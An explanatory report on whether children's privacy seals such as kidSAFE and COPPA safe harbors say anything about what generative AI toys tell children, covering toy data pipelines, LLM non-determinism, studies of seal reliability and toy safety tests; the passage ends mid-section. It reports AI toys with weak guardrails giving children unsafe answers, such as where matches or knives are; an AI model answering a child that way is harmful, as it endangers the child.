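# Privacy Seals and the Behaviour of Generative AI: What Certification Can and Cannot Assure

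## What a certificate claims, and how a talking toy works

A privacy seal is a badge that a company may display once a private programme has accepted that the company handles personal data according to certain written rules. In the United States, children's seals are based on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting data about a child under 13. Both the law and the seals are older than generative AI, which is software that generates new text, speech or images in response to input.

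Toy makers now build generative AI into stuffed animals and small robots. These AI toys hold open conversations with children, usually over the internet. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), the annual toy report of the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reports more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone and found makers selling the toys for children as young as three. When asked whether such a toy is safe to talk to, some makers point to a privacy seal. Whether the seal answers that question depends on what a certificate consists of and where the toy's words come from.

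### The five parts of a certificate

Certification is a statement by a body other than the maker that a product, process or organisation meets written requirements. The procedure for showing that it meets them is called conformity assessment. *Self Declaration and Attestation* (Merkel, 2021), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reduces this procedure to four questions: how the thing should perform, how anyone knows that it does, who says so, and what happens next week. Together with the thing itself, these give a certificate five parts: a claim, an object, evidence, a judge and a period of time.

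A certificate often claims less than its badge suggests. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a NIST primer, gives the example of a coffee pot. The buyer wants to know that the pot is electrically safe, but the standard covers only the cord, not the heating element. A pot could truthfully be certified to that standard and still give the buyer a shock. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2019), an international standard on assurance for software and systems, defines a claim more strictly than everyday use does. A claim must be true or false, concern a clearly defined property, and come with conditions, a duration and a limit on uncertainty. "This toy is safe to talk to" does not meet that definition, but "Version 3.2 of this toy, speaking English with the age set to 5, tells a child where to find matches in fewer than one conversation in 10,000" does, even if checking it would be too expensive.

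The object is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product, but it can also be a design, a service, a person, or the way an organisation runs its information security. A toy company can therefore hold a genuine certificate that covers none of its toys. For software, the version also matters, and ISO/IEC/IEEE note that claims usually relate to specified versions of a product.

Evidence comes from tests, inspections and audits. A laboratory tests a sample by a set method; an inspector examines an item or a design and relies more on professional judgement; an auditor reviews records. An audit of records can show that a company has a deletion policy and follows it, but not what a teddy bear tells a child about matches.

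As for the judge, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, sorts assessors by their interest in the object:

- **The maker (first party).** The result is a supplier's declaration of conformity, by far the commonest practice worldwide according to Merkel. Carnahan and Phelps consider it suitable where failure would do little harm, or where authorities can punish makers and pull bad products from the market. An outside consultant who works under the maker's control still counts as the maker.
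- **A customer or user (second party).** This includes consumer groups and regulators, because they represent users' interests. When U.S. PIRG buys toys and tests them, that is second-party assessment. The group is independent of the maker, though not of the people who use the toy.
- **An independent body (third party).** Only this kind of assessment leads to certification. US rules demand third-party testing of children's products for physical hazards, for instance. Merkel adds, in brackets, that the independent body does have a financial interest in the assessment itself.

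The period covers how long the statement holds and any follow-up work to keep it true. Assessors call this work surveillance. Some programmes do without it, while others require it. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, makes the certifiers of radio transmitters collect samples from suppliers or shops, test them again and report every year.

A seal is a badge that a certified or member company may display, and the requirements for earning it vary by programme. The Miko 3, a small robot, carries a children's privacy seal. Assurance, unlike a seal or certificate, is justified confidence in a stated claim, based on evidence that others can examine. The current edition of the standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), still builds assurance from claims, arguments and evidence. A published test without a certificate can therefore give more assurance than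 a certificate with little evidence behind it. The 2019 edition excluded services that someone operates on an ongoing basis, and the talking part of an AI toy is usually such a service.

### From microphone to loudspeaker

Suppose a five-year-old asks a toy where the matches are. The toy first has to start recording, and makers handle this differently. Murray and colleagues tested three working toys. Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy, recorded only while someone held down a button in its paw. The Miko 3 waited for a wake phrase such as "Hey Miko" and went on recording for ten seconds after the speaker finished. Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio (unrelated to the chatbot of that name), recorded everything near it whenever it was on, and surprised the testers by joining in when they were talking to each other.

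Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, often on another company's servers. Transcription mistakes carry through to the reply. The Miko 3's software sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko, dance" as "CS GO dance", and the robot began to talk about Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game for players aged 17 and over.

Before sending the text to the language model, the toy's software puts the maker's standing instructions in front of it, and sometimes the child's age and interests too. *If My Toy Could Talk* (2026) documents this arrangement in ToyTalk, a research system with which children design their own talking toys. An administrative instruction comes first, followed by a safety instruction, then the toy's profile, course material and guidance on tools, and finally the personality settings and the format of the reply. Parents can add to the instructions in some commercial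 toys. Curio lets them write a custom prompt, and Miko lets them block up to 15 words or phrases.

The language model that composes the reply often belongs to a company other than the toy maker. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the toy's owner could switch to other models through a web page. Curio's privacy policy lists OpenAI and Perplexity AI among the companies that may receive a child's information, but it doesn't make clear which model writes the toy's replies. OpenAI told Murray and colleagues that it doesn't allow users under 13 on its own models, while its usage policies leave it to toy makers to keep minors safe.

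Filters may check the child's words going into the model and the reply coming out. These filters, the instructions and the model's training together form the guardrails, the measures against unsafe output. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), a review of three AI toys by a US non-profit that rates media for families, attributes gaps in these guardrails to developers training the model on adult content and adding the child-safety layers afterwards. Finally, a synthetic voice reads the reply aloud, and the company may store some record of the exchange. Curio says that it deletes audio promptly and keeps transcripts for 90 days. Miko's policy allows it to keep biometric data for up to three years. Murray and colleagues could find no policy for Kumma.

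| Stage | What can go wrong with the data | What can go wrong with the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | Records people who never addressed the toy | Toy answers a sibling or the television |
| Speech recognition | Child's voice goes to an unnamed supplier | Wrong words reach the model |
| Instructions | Contain the child's name, age and interests | Leave out a topic, or fail to steer the model |
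| Language model | Supplier keeps the conversation | Composes an unsafe answer |
| Filters | One more company may receive the text | Let the answer through |
| Synthetic voice | Reply may repeat something the child confided | Makes a bad answer sound friendly |
| Storage | Leak, sale or overlong retention | Old conversations may feed into new replies |

Every stage in the table involves personal data. The instructions, the model and the filters, in the middle of the table, shape the wording of the toy's reply. A privacy programme addresses the data column, and a company can fix every fault there without changing anything the toy says.

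### Four invented toys

A privacy auditor could pass a talking toy bear without reservation even if it explains how to strike a match when a child asks about matches. The bear records only while a child presses its paw. Its maker gets a parent's consent first, deletes the audio within seconds and names every company that receives the transcribed text.

A toy parrot records the room all day, and its maker sells the recordings to advertisers. But the parrot can say only 400 sentences, all written by a nursery teacher.

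A toy owl that processes all its data inside the house, stores none of it, and refers every question about danger to an adult has good privacy and safe speech. A toy robot that films children's faces without asking anyone's permission and tells them where to find knives has neither.

Since all four toys are possible, neither property follows from the other. Real toys roughly match the mixed cases. Mattel's Hello Barbie, a talking doll from 2015, spoke only lines that human writers had prepared, but a public backlash over hacking and privacy drove it off the market. Murray and colleagues call a push-to-talk button the safest way for a toy to listen. Kumma had one, but it also had the least consistent guardrails of the three toys. Grok, which recorded everything, turned away more of the testers' questions.

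A company that is careful about data is probably careful about other things, so a seal might still be weak evidence of decent guardrails. The same tests support this a little, because the toy with the weakest limits on what it would say was also the only one without a data policy that could be found. But three toys are too few to establish a pattern, and even if the correlation held across makers, a parent could not be sure from a seal that a particular toy had decent guardrails.

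### Where privacy and speech meet

The two properties sometimes affect each other, and transcripts are the clearest example. Curio's app shows parents the full text of each conversation, which lets them catch a bad reply but also leaves a company holding a written record of what their child confides. Common Sense Media found transcripts for Curio's Grem and for a toy called Bondu, but none for the Miko 3. Miko instead offers a summary, which reported 19 minutes of use for a week in which Murray and colleagues used the robot for over an hour.

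A toy can also collect data by talking. If it introduces itself as a best friend and asks what makes a child sad, children will answer. Memory also affects both privacy and behaviour. In its ordinary mode, the Miko 3 carried nothing over from one prompt to the next, which made it duller to talk to but gave conversations fewer ways to drift into unsuitable subjects.

The hard conflict is between deleting a child's data and keeping enough to investigate complaints. If a parent complains in the fourth month about something the toy said in the first, a 90-day rule will already have deleted the transcript. The audio is gone even in the first week, so nobody can check whether speech recognition garbled the question. Keeping everything would help investigators, but at the expense of the child's privacy. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42 per cent of parents wanted AI toys to save no data. A maker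 could keep only the conversations that a filter flags, but that would discard the replies the filter missed, which most need investigating.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Murray and colleagues found that their toys did not always give the same answer twice, and they describe the replies they published as a sample. An investigator without a transcript therefore cannot rely on repeating a question to find out what a toy said.

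A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how likely the software is to pick lower-scoring tokens. The software then makes a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Take three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, they come up about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time. At 0.5, the top-scoring token's share rises to 87 per cent. Each token drawn is added to the text the model uses to produce the next one, so a single different draw can change the rest of the reply. After "Matches are", for example, one draw could lead to "for grown-ups" and another to "usually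 in the kitchen".

At a temperature of zero the software always takes the top token, so the reply ought to be the same every time, but it often isn't. Computers round the results of their sums, so the order of addition matters. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if you add from the left, and to 101 if you add the two small numbers first. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) holds that rounding is only half of the explanation, and takes the other half from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. A server processes requests from different people in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the sums. Other people's requests can therefore shift the scores very slightly. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) adds that a difference in the last binary digit is enough to swap two tokens that are nearly tied.

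In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), repeating the exact same prompt at temperature zero gave distinct outputs in about 24 per cent of runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and about 9 per cent with the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Altering the prompt slightly raised those figures to 57 and 27 per cent. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run produced a new answer. Many of these differences will be harmless changes of wording, since the temperature-zero replies still shared most of their vocabulary.

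Engineers can remove this kind of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against doing so, describes serving software that returns bit-for-bit identical output for the same input, whatever else is in the batch. That would help the investigator with the missing transcript, provided somebody remembered the question word for word and the toy had kept the same model and settings. It would help a certifier much less, because children mumble, change the subject and invent words rather than repeat test prompts. Even a perfectly repeatable toy would answer untested questions with replies that nobody had checked.

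Older talking toys chose their replies from a script that a reviewer could read in full. Hello Barbie, for example, sent a child's words to a server, which returned the most relevant of thousands of written lines. At a minute a line, a reviewer could read 5,000 lines in about two working weeks. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026) contrasts such constrained systems with current toys, which use language models similar to those in adult chatbots. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 20-token replies is around 10 to the power of 94. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the rest are still too many for a reviewer to list. Even with a complete script, a reviewer who approves the line "That sounds like fun!" cannot know what a child will have said just before it.

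## How children's privacy seals are awarded and how reliable they have been

A children's privacy seal in the United States usually comes from a safe harbor programme, which is a private certification scheme whose rules the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved. kidSAFE, which awarded the Miko 3 its seal, runs one of these programmes. The FTC enforces COPPA, and it treats a company that joins a safe harbor programme and follows its rules as complying with that law. Some proposals for AI legislation would copy this arrangement.

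### From an approved rulebook to a badge

An industry group or company that wants to run a programme must submit its rules to the FTC for approval. The FTC must give the public a chance to comment and decide within 180 days. The rules have to protect children about as well as the FTC's own COPPA rule, or better. The applicant must also show that it will independently assess every member at least once a year and can discipline members who break the rules. Approval doesn't need to be renewed, but the FTC can revoke it.

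A company that wants the seal then applies to the programme and pays a fee. The programme's reviewer looks at the company's policies, its practices and what it tells the public. For a talking toy, the main questions under the COPPA rule are these:

- Does the maker tell parents what it collects, how it uses the data and who else receives it?
- Does it get verifiable consent from a parent before collecting anything? The rule has some exceptions, including one for certain voice recordings if the maker's online notice explains how it uses them.
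- Can parents see what the company holds about their child, have it deleted and stop further collection?
- Does the toy demand more data than the activity needs?
- Does the company keep the data secure, and delete it once the reason for collecting it has gone?

If the reviewer finds faults, the company can fix them. For its audited seals, kidSAFE advises the company on the fixes and awards the seal once they are made. The programme must then reassess the company every year. It must also keep complaints, disciplinary records and assessment results for at least three years, in case the FTC asks for them.

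In return, members gain some protection from the law. kidSAFE's *FTC Approved COPPA Safe Harbor* advertises "deemed compliance" and says this helps shield certified products from FTC fines. Another programme, PRIVO, makes a more guarded claim in *What is a COPPA Safe Harbor and why work with one*, which says members will "in most circumstances" face the programme's own review instead of a formal FTC investigation. A toy maker therefore has a reason to want the seal even if no parent ever looks at it. But the protection covers only COPPA, a law about data, so it doesn't apply to a complaint that a toy told a child where to find knives.

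### The 2025 rule

In 2025 the FTC amended the COPPA rule for the first time since 2013, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Several of the changes matter to toy makers. The rule now counts biometric identifiers as personal information, which would include a voiceprint or face scan that software can use to recognise a child. Companies need a written retention policy that parents can read, and they may not keep children's data indefinitely. Parents can also agree to the collection of data without agreeing that the company may pass it to others for purposes that aren't integral to the service. A toy that depends on another company's language model could presumably still send the child's words to that company even if the parents refuse, since it can't answer without doing so.

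The certifiers had to act sooner. Each programme had 90 days from the rule's publication, until July 2025, to post a public list of its members and of every website or service it has certified (FTC, 2025). The list has to name products because a company may have one certified and leave out the rest. The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), better known for its age ratings on video games, had warned that a list of companies alone would mislead parents about which products were certified. If a programme has certified an app on only one operating system, the list must make that clear.

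By October 2025 the programmes also had to expand their annual reports to the FTC. Each report now lists every member, every certified product and every company that left during the year. It describes the programme's business model, including any extra services it sells to members, such as training. It includes copies of complaints about breaches of the programme's rules, but only those the programme received. It describes each disciplinary action and how the programme decides when to discipline members. Every three years, programmes must submit a separate report on the technology and methods they use to assess members.

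The yearly assessment now explicitly covers security as well as privacy. kidSAFE objected that this went beyond the programmes' competence and would raise their fees, and ESRB complained that it would turn them into "data security system auditors". The Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), run by the non-profit BBB National Programs, replied that it had been doing such reviews for over 20 years, and BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* welcomes the change as a clarification. The disagreement makes the seals harder to compare, because all three programmes were certifying companies under the same federal rule, which had always required companies to keep children's data secure.

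The FTC rejected a proposal to publish the assessments, reasoning that they may contain trade secrets and that publicity might discourage programmes from identifying faults. It also doesn't require programmes to include in their annual reports any faults that companies fix promptly without being disciplined. A report with no disciplinary actions might therefore mean that members had no faults, that they had many but fixed them quickly, or that the reviewer hardly looked. Parents can't request the underlying records, though FTC staff can.

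### What the kidSAFE seals require

kidSAFE offers seven seals. The four below cover very different amounts of checking. The descriptions come from kidSAFE's *About our seals* and from the programme's pages on individual seals. The remaining three are +EDU CERTIFIED, CYBER SECURED and CREATOR.

| Seal | Published requirements | What they include about a toy's replies |
|---|---|---|
| LISTED | The product is designed and intended for children, families or schools | Nothing |
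| SAFE CERTIFIED | Basic safety rules: safety measures for chat and social features; online safety rules and information; procedures for complaints; parental controls; age-appropriate content, advertising and marketing | "Age-appropriate content" and chat safety, with no stated test of replies |
| +COPPA CERTIFIED | The basic safety rules, plus neutral age questions, parental notice and consent, parental access to data, data security, a privacy policy that complies with COPPA, and oversight by kidSAFE | The same as SAFE CERTIFIED |
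| AI DEVELOPER | Attendance at educational seminars; procedures for handling complaints about AI safety | Only complaints that consumers make |

A +COPPA seal covers somewhat more than privacy. Its holder has also met the basic safety rules that apply to the product, and these rules mention content and chat. On its page for the kidSAFE SAFE CERTIFIED seal, the programme invites makers of chatbots, interactive toys and AI toys to apply, and describes the seal as a way to verify that a product is "age-appropriate and safely designed". A toy maker who cites one of these seals when asked about safety is therefore giving an answer that is at least partly relevant.

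However, the published descriptions don't mention any test of a language model's replies. They include no list of questions to put to a toy, no minimum number of conversations and no minimum share of acceptable replies. An auditor may have fuller instructions, and may well talk to the toy for a while, but a parent can't tell from the seal whether this happened, for how long or how the toy replied.

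A reviewer can check an ordinary app for "age-appropriate content" by looking through every picture and story in it. With a generative toy, the reviewer would have to sample its conversations and decide how many bad replies to tolerate. The rule about chat may have been written for a different danger, since the examples of social features on kidSAFE's page refer to chat between users, where the usual worry is a stranger. The usual precautions are moderators, word filters and a button for reporting someone, but in a conversation with a toy, the maker's own product could be the source of the harm.

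kidSAFE calls its AI DEVELOPER seal a "participant seal" for child-directed products with AI features, and says it demonstrates the developer's "commitment" to safe, ethical and age-appropriate design. A company does not need to hold another seal first. It signs up and pays for membership, receives and posts the seal, attends relevant seminars, addresses any AI safety problems or complaints that consumers report, and repeats the process every year.

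None of these steps is a review of the product. Companies receive the AI DEVELOPER badge at the second step, before they have to attend a seminar, whereas they receive the SAFE CERTIFIED badge at the fourth, after an audit and repairs. The AI DEVELOPER seal therefore shows membership rather than certification. kidSAFE doesn't hide this, but the seal is meant for display on qualifying products, and a shopper who sees "AI" and "kidSAFE" on a badge is unlikely to know the order of the steps.

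### Other programmes

"Certified" can refer to a whole company under one programme and to a single app under another. The programmes also sell different services. PRIVO, an approved safe harbor since 2004, offers consulting, age checks and tools for obtaining parental consent alongside certification, according to its *COPPA Rule Update 2026*. ESRB members display a seal that links to a confirmation page on ESRB's website, which makes the seal harder to fake. ESRB assesses the content of games separately from privacy, through its age ratings.

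European law gives a company with a certificate less protection than an American company gets from a safe harbor programme. Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides for voluntary certificates that cover particular ways of processing personal data but, like the American ones, don't cover what a toy says. One example is Europrivacy, which the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, approved in 2022 as the first seal valid across the EU. A certificate lasts at most three years. It doesn't reduce the company's legal responsibility, though a regulator may take it into account when deciding on a fine.

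### Edelman's test of web seals

A seal should make a parent more confident only if good companies are more likely to hold it than bad ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

$$P(\text{seal} \mid \text{trustworthy}) > P(\text{seal} \mid \text{untrustworthy})$$

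The condition is weak, since a seal could meet it and still go to many bad companies. Edelman suspected that some web seals failed even that condition because of adverse selection. If a seal is easy to get, the companies that struggle most to earn trust in other ways have the most to gain from buying one.

To measure how websites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software entered a new email address in every web form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on virtual computers and scanned the computers for spyware. Edelman combined the results for about half a million popular sites with the membership lists of TRUSTe, the best-known certifier at the time, and BBBOnLine, a competitor run by the Better Business Bureau.

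Of the 924 TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample, 50 (5.4 per cent) were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's standards, compared with 2.5 per cent of sites without the seal. The seal failed the condition above because untrustworthy sites were more likely to hold it (0.38 per cent) than trustworthy ones (0.17 per cent). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have become more suspicious on seeing the seal.

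Edelman checked whether TRUSTe's members failed the automated test more often simply because they ran more complicated sites, with more ways to fail. When he compared only sites that had web forms or offered downloads, the effect shrank but remained statistically significant. It also remained when he controlled for a site's popularity and for whether its address ended in .com or .org.

TRUSTe's membership seems to have become less trustworthy over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, while 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. This part of the study is less reliable because Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years and judged them all by their later conduct.

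BBBOnLine did better than TRUSTe, with only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1 per cent) found untrustworthy. With so few sites, though, the difference from uncertified ones could be chance. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record on complaints and go through a detailed evaluation, while TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. But BBBOnLine's process was slow and built up a backlog, and it had issued only 631 certificates when it closed to new applicants. A programme that tested every AI toy through long conversations would probably also be slow and build up a backlog.

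TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of these findings, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. However, Edelman reports that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none of them required a member to change anything, and that it had revoked two certificates in ten years.

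TRUSTe could have made a better objection, that SiteAdvisor was testing for things the seal didn't cover. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict the software a site offered or how many emails it sent, so a site could bombard people with messages and still comply. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answers that users read such seals as a general sign of good business. He is probably right about the users, but his study therefore tests sites against what people took the seal to mean, and is weaker evidence of whether TRUSTe enforced its own rules.

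### What certified children's apps did with data

*Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) came closer to testing children's seals by the seals' own standards. The study examined 5,855 popular free Android apps from a section of Google's app store for children's products, where developers promise to comply with COPPA. The researchers ran each app for ten minutes while a program called the Monkey tapped the screen at random. Modified software on the phone logged what data the app accessed and where it sent that data.

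The Monkey taps at random and can't sign a form or otherwise prove that it is a parent. If it can make an app send out a child's location, so can a child, and the app has evidently not obtained a parent's consent. In a trial on 401 apps, the Monkey missed 39 per cent of the screens that a human tester reached, so the results are a minimum.

The researchers then looked for apps certified by the seven safe harbor programmes that existed at the time. Only kidSAFE and CARU published lists, so for the rest the team searched the web for seals, privacy policies and confirmation pages. They found 237 apps in total.

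| Programme | Apps tested | Sent location or contact details | Sent persistent identifiers | Sent data unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARU | 66 | 1 | 38 | 25 |
| PRIVO | 57 | 7 | 44 | 23 |
| ESRB | 43 | 1 | 27 | 12 |
| kidSAFE | 42 | 4 | 29 | 6 |
| TRUSTe | 24 | 10 | 16 | 11 |
| iKeepSafe | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrity (Aristotle) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All certified apps | 237 | 24 | 156 | 77 |

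A persistent identifier is a number, such as a phone's serial number, that lets companies recognise a device over time. Sending one can be legal under COPPA if the company uses it only to run its service, so the fourth column is the weakest evidence of wrongdoing. Sending location and contact details is harder to excuse. About 10 per cent of certified apps sent them without consent, twice the rate among all the children's apps. A third of certified apps also sent identifiers to advertising and analytics companies whose terms forbid the use of their software in children's apps, compared with 19 per cent of the full set.

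Reyes and colleagues conclude that certified apps were not appreciably better than other apps and may have been worse. I put more weight on the first claim than the second.

TRUSTe certified 10 of the 24 certified apps that sent location or contact details. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate for certified apps falls to 6.6 per cent, not far above the 4.8 per cent for all children's apps. TRUSTe's apps, 24 in all, came from only seven companies, and apps from the same developer tend to share code, so a few careless developers could have produced much of the difference. Unlike Edelman's study of websites, this study didn't adjust for size or complexity.

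The programmes may also differ from one another. Only 2 of the 109 apps certified by CARU or ESRB sent location or contact details, which is below the general rate, but with numbers this small the difference could be due to chance. Parents who learn that a toy has "a COPPA seal" may want to check which programme issued it.

Reyes and colleagues stress that they found potential violations and didn't establish that anyone broke the law. Their data are also old, and their sample was small because they had to search websites for seals. Lists of certified products have been public since July 2025, so a researcher could now repeat the comparison without that search.

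### When regulators checked the certifiers

Regulators have found that some certifiers skipped checks. In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over charges that it had misled consumers. TRUSTe said on its website that it rechecked every certified company each year, but according to the FTC, it failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also said that TRUSTe let members keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

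TRUSTe paid $200,000. The final order, approved by the FTC (2015) the following March, also barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep detailed records of its COPPA work for ten years. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, called the problems isolated and said the company had conducted its reviews in a majority of cases (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). Even if he was right, a parent who saw a badge in those years couldn't tell whether TRUSTe had rechecked the company displaying it.

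The second TRUSTe case concerned the quality of its reviews of children's websites. New York's attorney general investigated Hasbro and Roblox, both certified under TRUSTe's safe harbor programme, and found other companies' trackers on their sites. According to the law firm Hunton's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees Settlement New York Attorney General* (2017), the attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of "most or all" of its 32 customers for such trackers. TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle the case.

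TRUSTe's general counsel, Hilary Wandall, gave the company's side in *New York AG settles with TRUSTe over COPPA safe harbor program*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She said that TRUSTe did scan websites at the time, but without a formal process, and that the two companies had given it an incomplete picture of what was on their sites, perhaps because they didn't know about the trackers themselves. This is plausible, since website owners often add other companies' code without knowing everything it does. But a review that depends on a company's own account will miss the faults the company doesn't know about. The settlement required a dedicated team to scan a substantial part of each children's site. For an AI toy, the nearest equivalent would be to talk to the toy as well as read its maker's description of the guardrails.

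Companies can also claim membership of a seal programme after they have lost it. CARU expelled the game developer Miniclip from its programme in 2015, but Miniclip kept claiming membership until mid-2019. The FTC settled the case in 2020 without a fine. IAPP's *Oversight transparency of COPPA safe harbors debated* describes how Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, complained that the public still didn't know why CARU had expelled Miniclip. He wanted the FTC to vote regularly on whether each programme should keep its approval, and to stop the programmes' affiliates from selling consulting to members. The 2025 rule included neither measure, although the FTC now learns every year which companies have left.

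The FTC has removed one programme from its list. Early in 2021 it warned Aristotle International, which had run an approved programme since 2012, that the company might not be monitoring its members properly. The FTC found Aristotle's response inadequate, and staff told the company they planned to recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, before the commissioners could vote. In August the FTC announced that this was the first removal since the COPPA rule took effect two decades earlier. PRIVO welcomed the removal and said that not all safe harbors are equal to the task. Its executives were also lobbying in Washington to keep the safe harbor system in any new law.

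In each of these cases, the public learned of the problem only after someone outside the programme acted. This is partly because faults that certifiers catch in private don't make the news. Enforcement records can therefore show that certifiers sometimes fail, but not how often.

### The certifier's customer

A company that applies for a seal pays the organisation that decides whether it deserves one. Certifying the company brings in a fee this year and probably next year, while turning it away brings in less and may send it to a more lenient competitor. When the FTC removed Aristotle, Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, called this arrangement "a clear conflict of interest".

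TRUSTe's $200,000 settlement comes to less than $200 for each of the more than 1,000 reviews it missed. According to Edelman, TRUSTe charged members up to $7,999 a year for its web seal. If a proper review costs more than $200 in staff time, TRUSTe may have saved money by skipping reviews, even after paying the settlement. This comparison leaves out legal costs and damage to its reputation, which may have mattered more.

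Edelman suggests that a certifier can rely for years on the good reputation of its earliest members, because some people learn slowly, or never learn, that its seal means little. This weakens what ought to be the main restraint on certifiers, which is the risk that people will ignore the seal, companies will stop paying for it and the programme will collapse. Children's safe harbor programmes also offer protection from the FTC, so companies would have a reason to join even if every parent ignored the seal.

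The conflict of interest grows when the certifier sells other services, because a programme that has sold a company its consent system may be reluctant to find fault with that system. CARU told the FTC that it avoids the problem by charging members only for the review and not requiring them to buy anything else. ESRB denied that conflicts of interest are built into safe harbor programmes, and pointed to the FTC's oversight. In 2025 the FTC decided against adding rules on conflicts because it expected the new reports to let it monitor the programmes well enough.

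The programmes' best defence is that they do most of their useful work in private. Dona Fraser, a vice president who spoke for CARU after the Miniclip settlement, said that expulsions are rare "because the goal is really to work with companies". The programme and the company usually go back and forth a lot, and the company has to leave only if it insists on breaking the rules. TRUSTe similarly said that every site had to change something before it was certified. ESRB argued that requiring programmes to disclose every fix would discourage companies from joining. On this view, few expulsions are a sign of success, and a company that expects publicity will hide its faults from the reviewer.

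This defence is reasonable, and neither Edelman nor Reyes and colleagues refute it. Both studies compared companies with seals to companies without them at a given time. If companies with worse practices are more likely to seek certification, a programme could improve every member's practices and its members could still be worse than average. To measure the improvement, someone would have to test the same products before and after certification. The programmes could do this with their own records, but outside researchers can't use those records because the assessments are confidential.

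Even so, a parent choosing a toy needs to know how it handles data now, and knowing that it has improved doesn't tell them that. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they negligently approve a bad site, or having regulators publish complaints about certified sites. Either would give certifiers a reason to be strict that doesn't depend on the companies they certify. Under the 2025 rule, complaints go to the FTC, which has no duty to publish them.

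## What toy safety standards test

An AI toy has to meet the same rules on choking, fire, chemicals and other physical hazards as any other toy, whether or not it carries a privacy seal. These rules involve testing the toy itself, which the published descriptions of the privacy seals don't require. Parents seem to want something similar for a toy's speech. BSI's *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), a survey of 1,000 parents by the UK's national standards body, found that 91 per cent thought a recognised safety mark for AI toys would be important. BSI points to car seats and traditional toys as examples of what standards can do. Whether a standard could do the same for a talking toy depends on why the physical tests work.

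### How a toy gets its certificate

Committees at ASTM International, a private standards body, write and revise the main American toy standard, ASTM F963. The current edition, *ASTM F963-23* (2023), covers toys for children under 14. Its age limits vary with the hazard and with what children can cope with at each age. F963 has also been federal law since 2008. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) enforces it, and revisions become mandatory unless the CPSC rejects them.

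A toy maker first decides what age of child the toy is for. Printing "3+" on the box doesn't by itself exempt the toy from the rules for under-threes, because under CPSC's *Small Parts* it also matters whether people commonly recognise the product as one for children that young. The maker then sends samples to an independent, CPSC-accepted laboratory. If they pass, the maker or importer issues a Children's Product Certificate listing the rules the toy meets. CPSC guidance also requires retesting periodically and after any material change to the toy.

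Despite its name, the certificate is the maker's own declaration, though an independent laboratory must supply the evidence. The maker pays the laboratory, which creates the same conflict of interest as with privacy seals. Feldman (2026) said in *Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission* that the agency was revoking the accreditation of Chinese laboratories that had issued falsified reports.

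In the European Union, every toy needs a CE marking, which the maker applies. The maker can assess its own toy if it has followed harmonised standards (mainly the EN 71 series) that cover all the relevant requirements, so a toy can carry the marking without being tested by anyone else. If no such standards exist, or the maker has followed them only in part, a notified body must examine a sample of the toy.

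### A bear's eye in the test cylinder

The plastic eyes on a plush bear made for two-year-olds could come off and block a child's airway. The test for this hazard uses an open cylinder 1.25 inches (32 mm) across, with a sloping floor that makes it between 1 and 2.25 inches deep. According to CPSC's *Small Parts Ban and Choking Hazard Labeling*, this is roughly the size of the fully expanded throat of a child under three.

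Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a technician checks whether the whole bear fits inside the cylinder, in any position and without squeezing. If it did, it would fail at once. This one is far too big, so the technician next treats it as a toddler might. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) has separate methods for different ages. For children between 18 and 36 months, the technician drops the bear four times from three feet onto a hard floor, bends, twists and squeezes its parts, and pulls on each eye with a force of 15 pounds.

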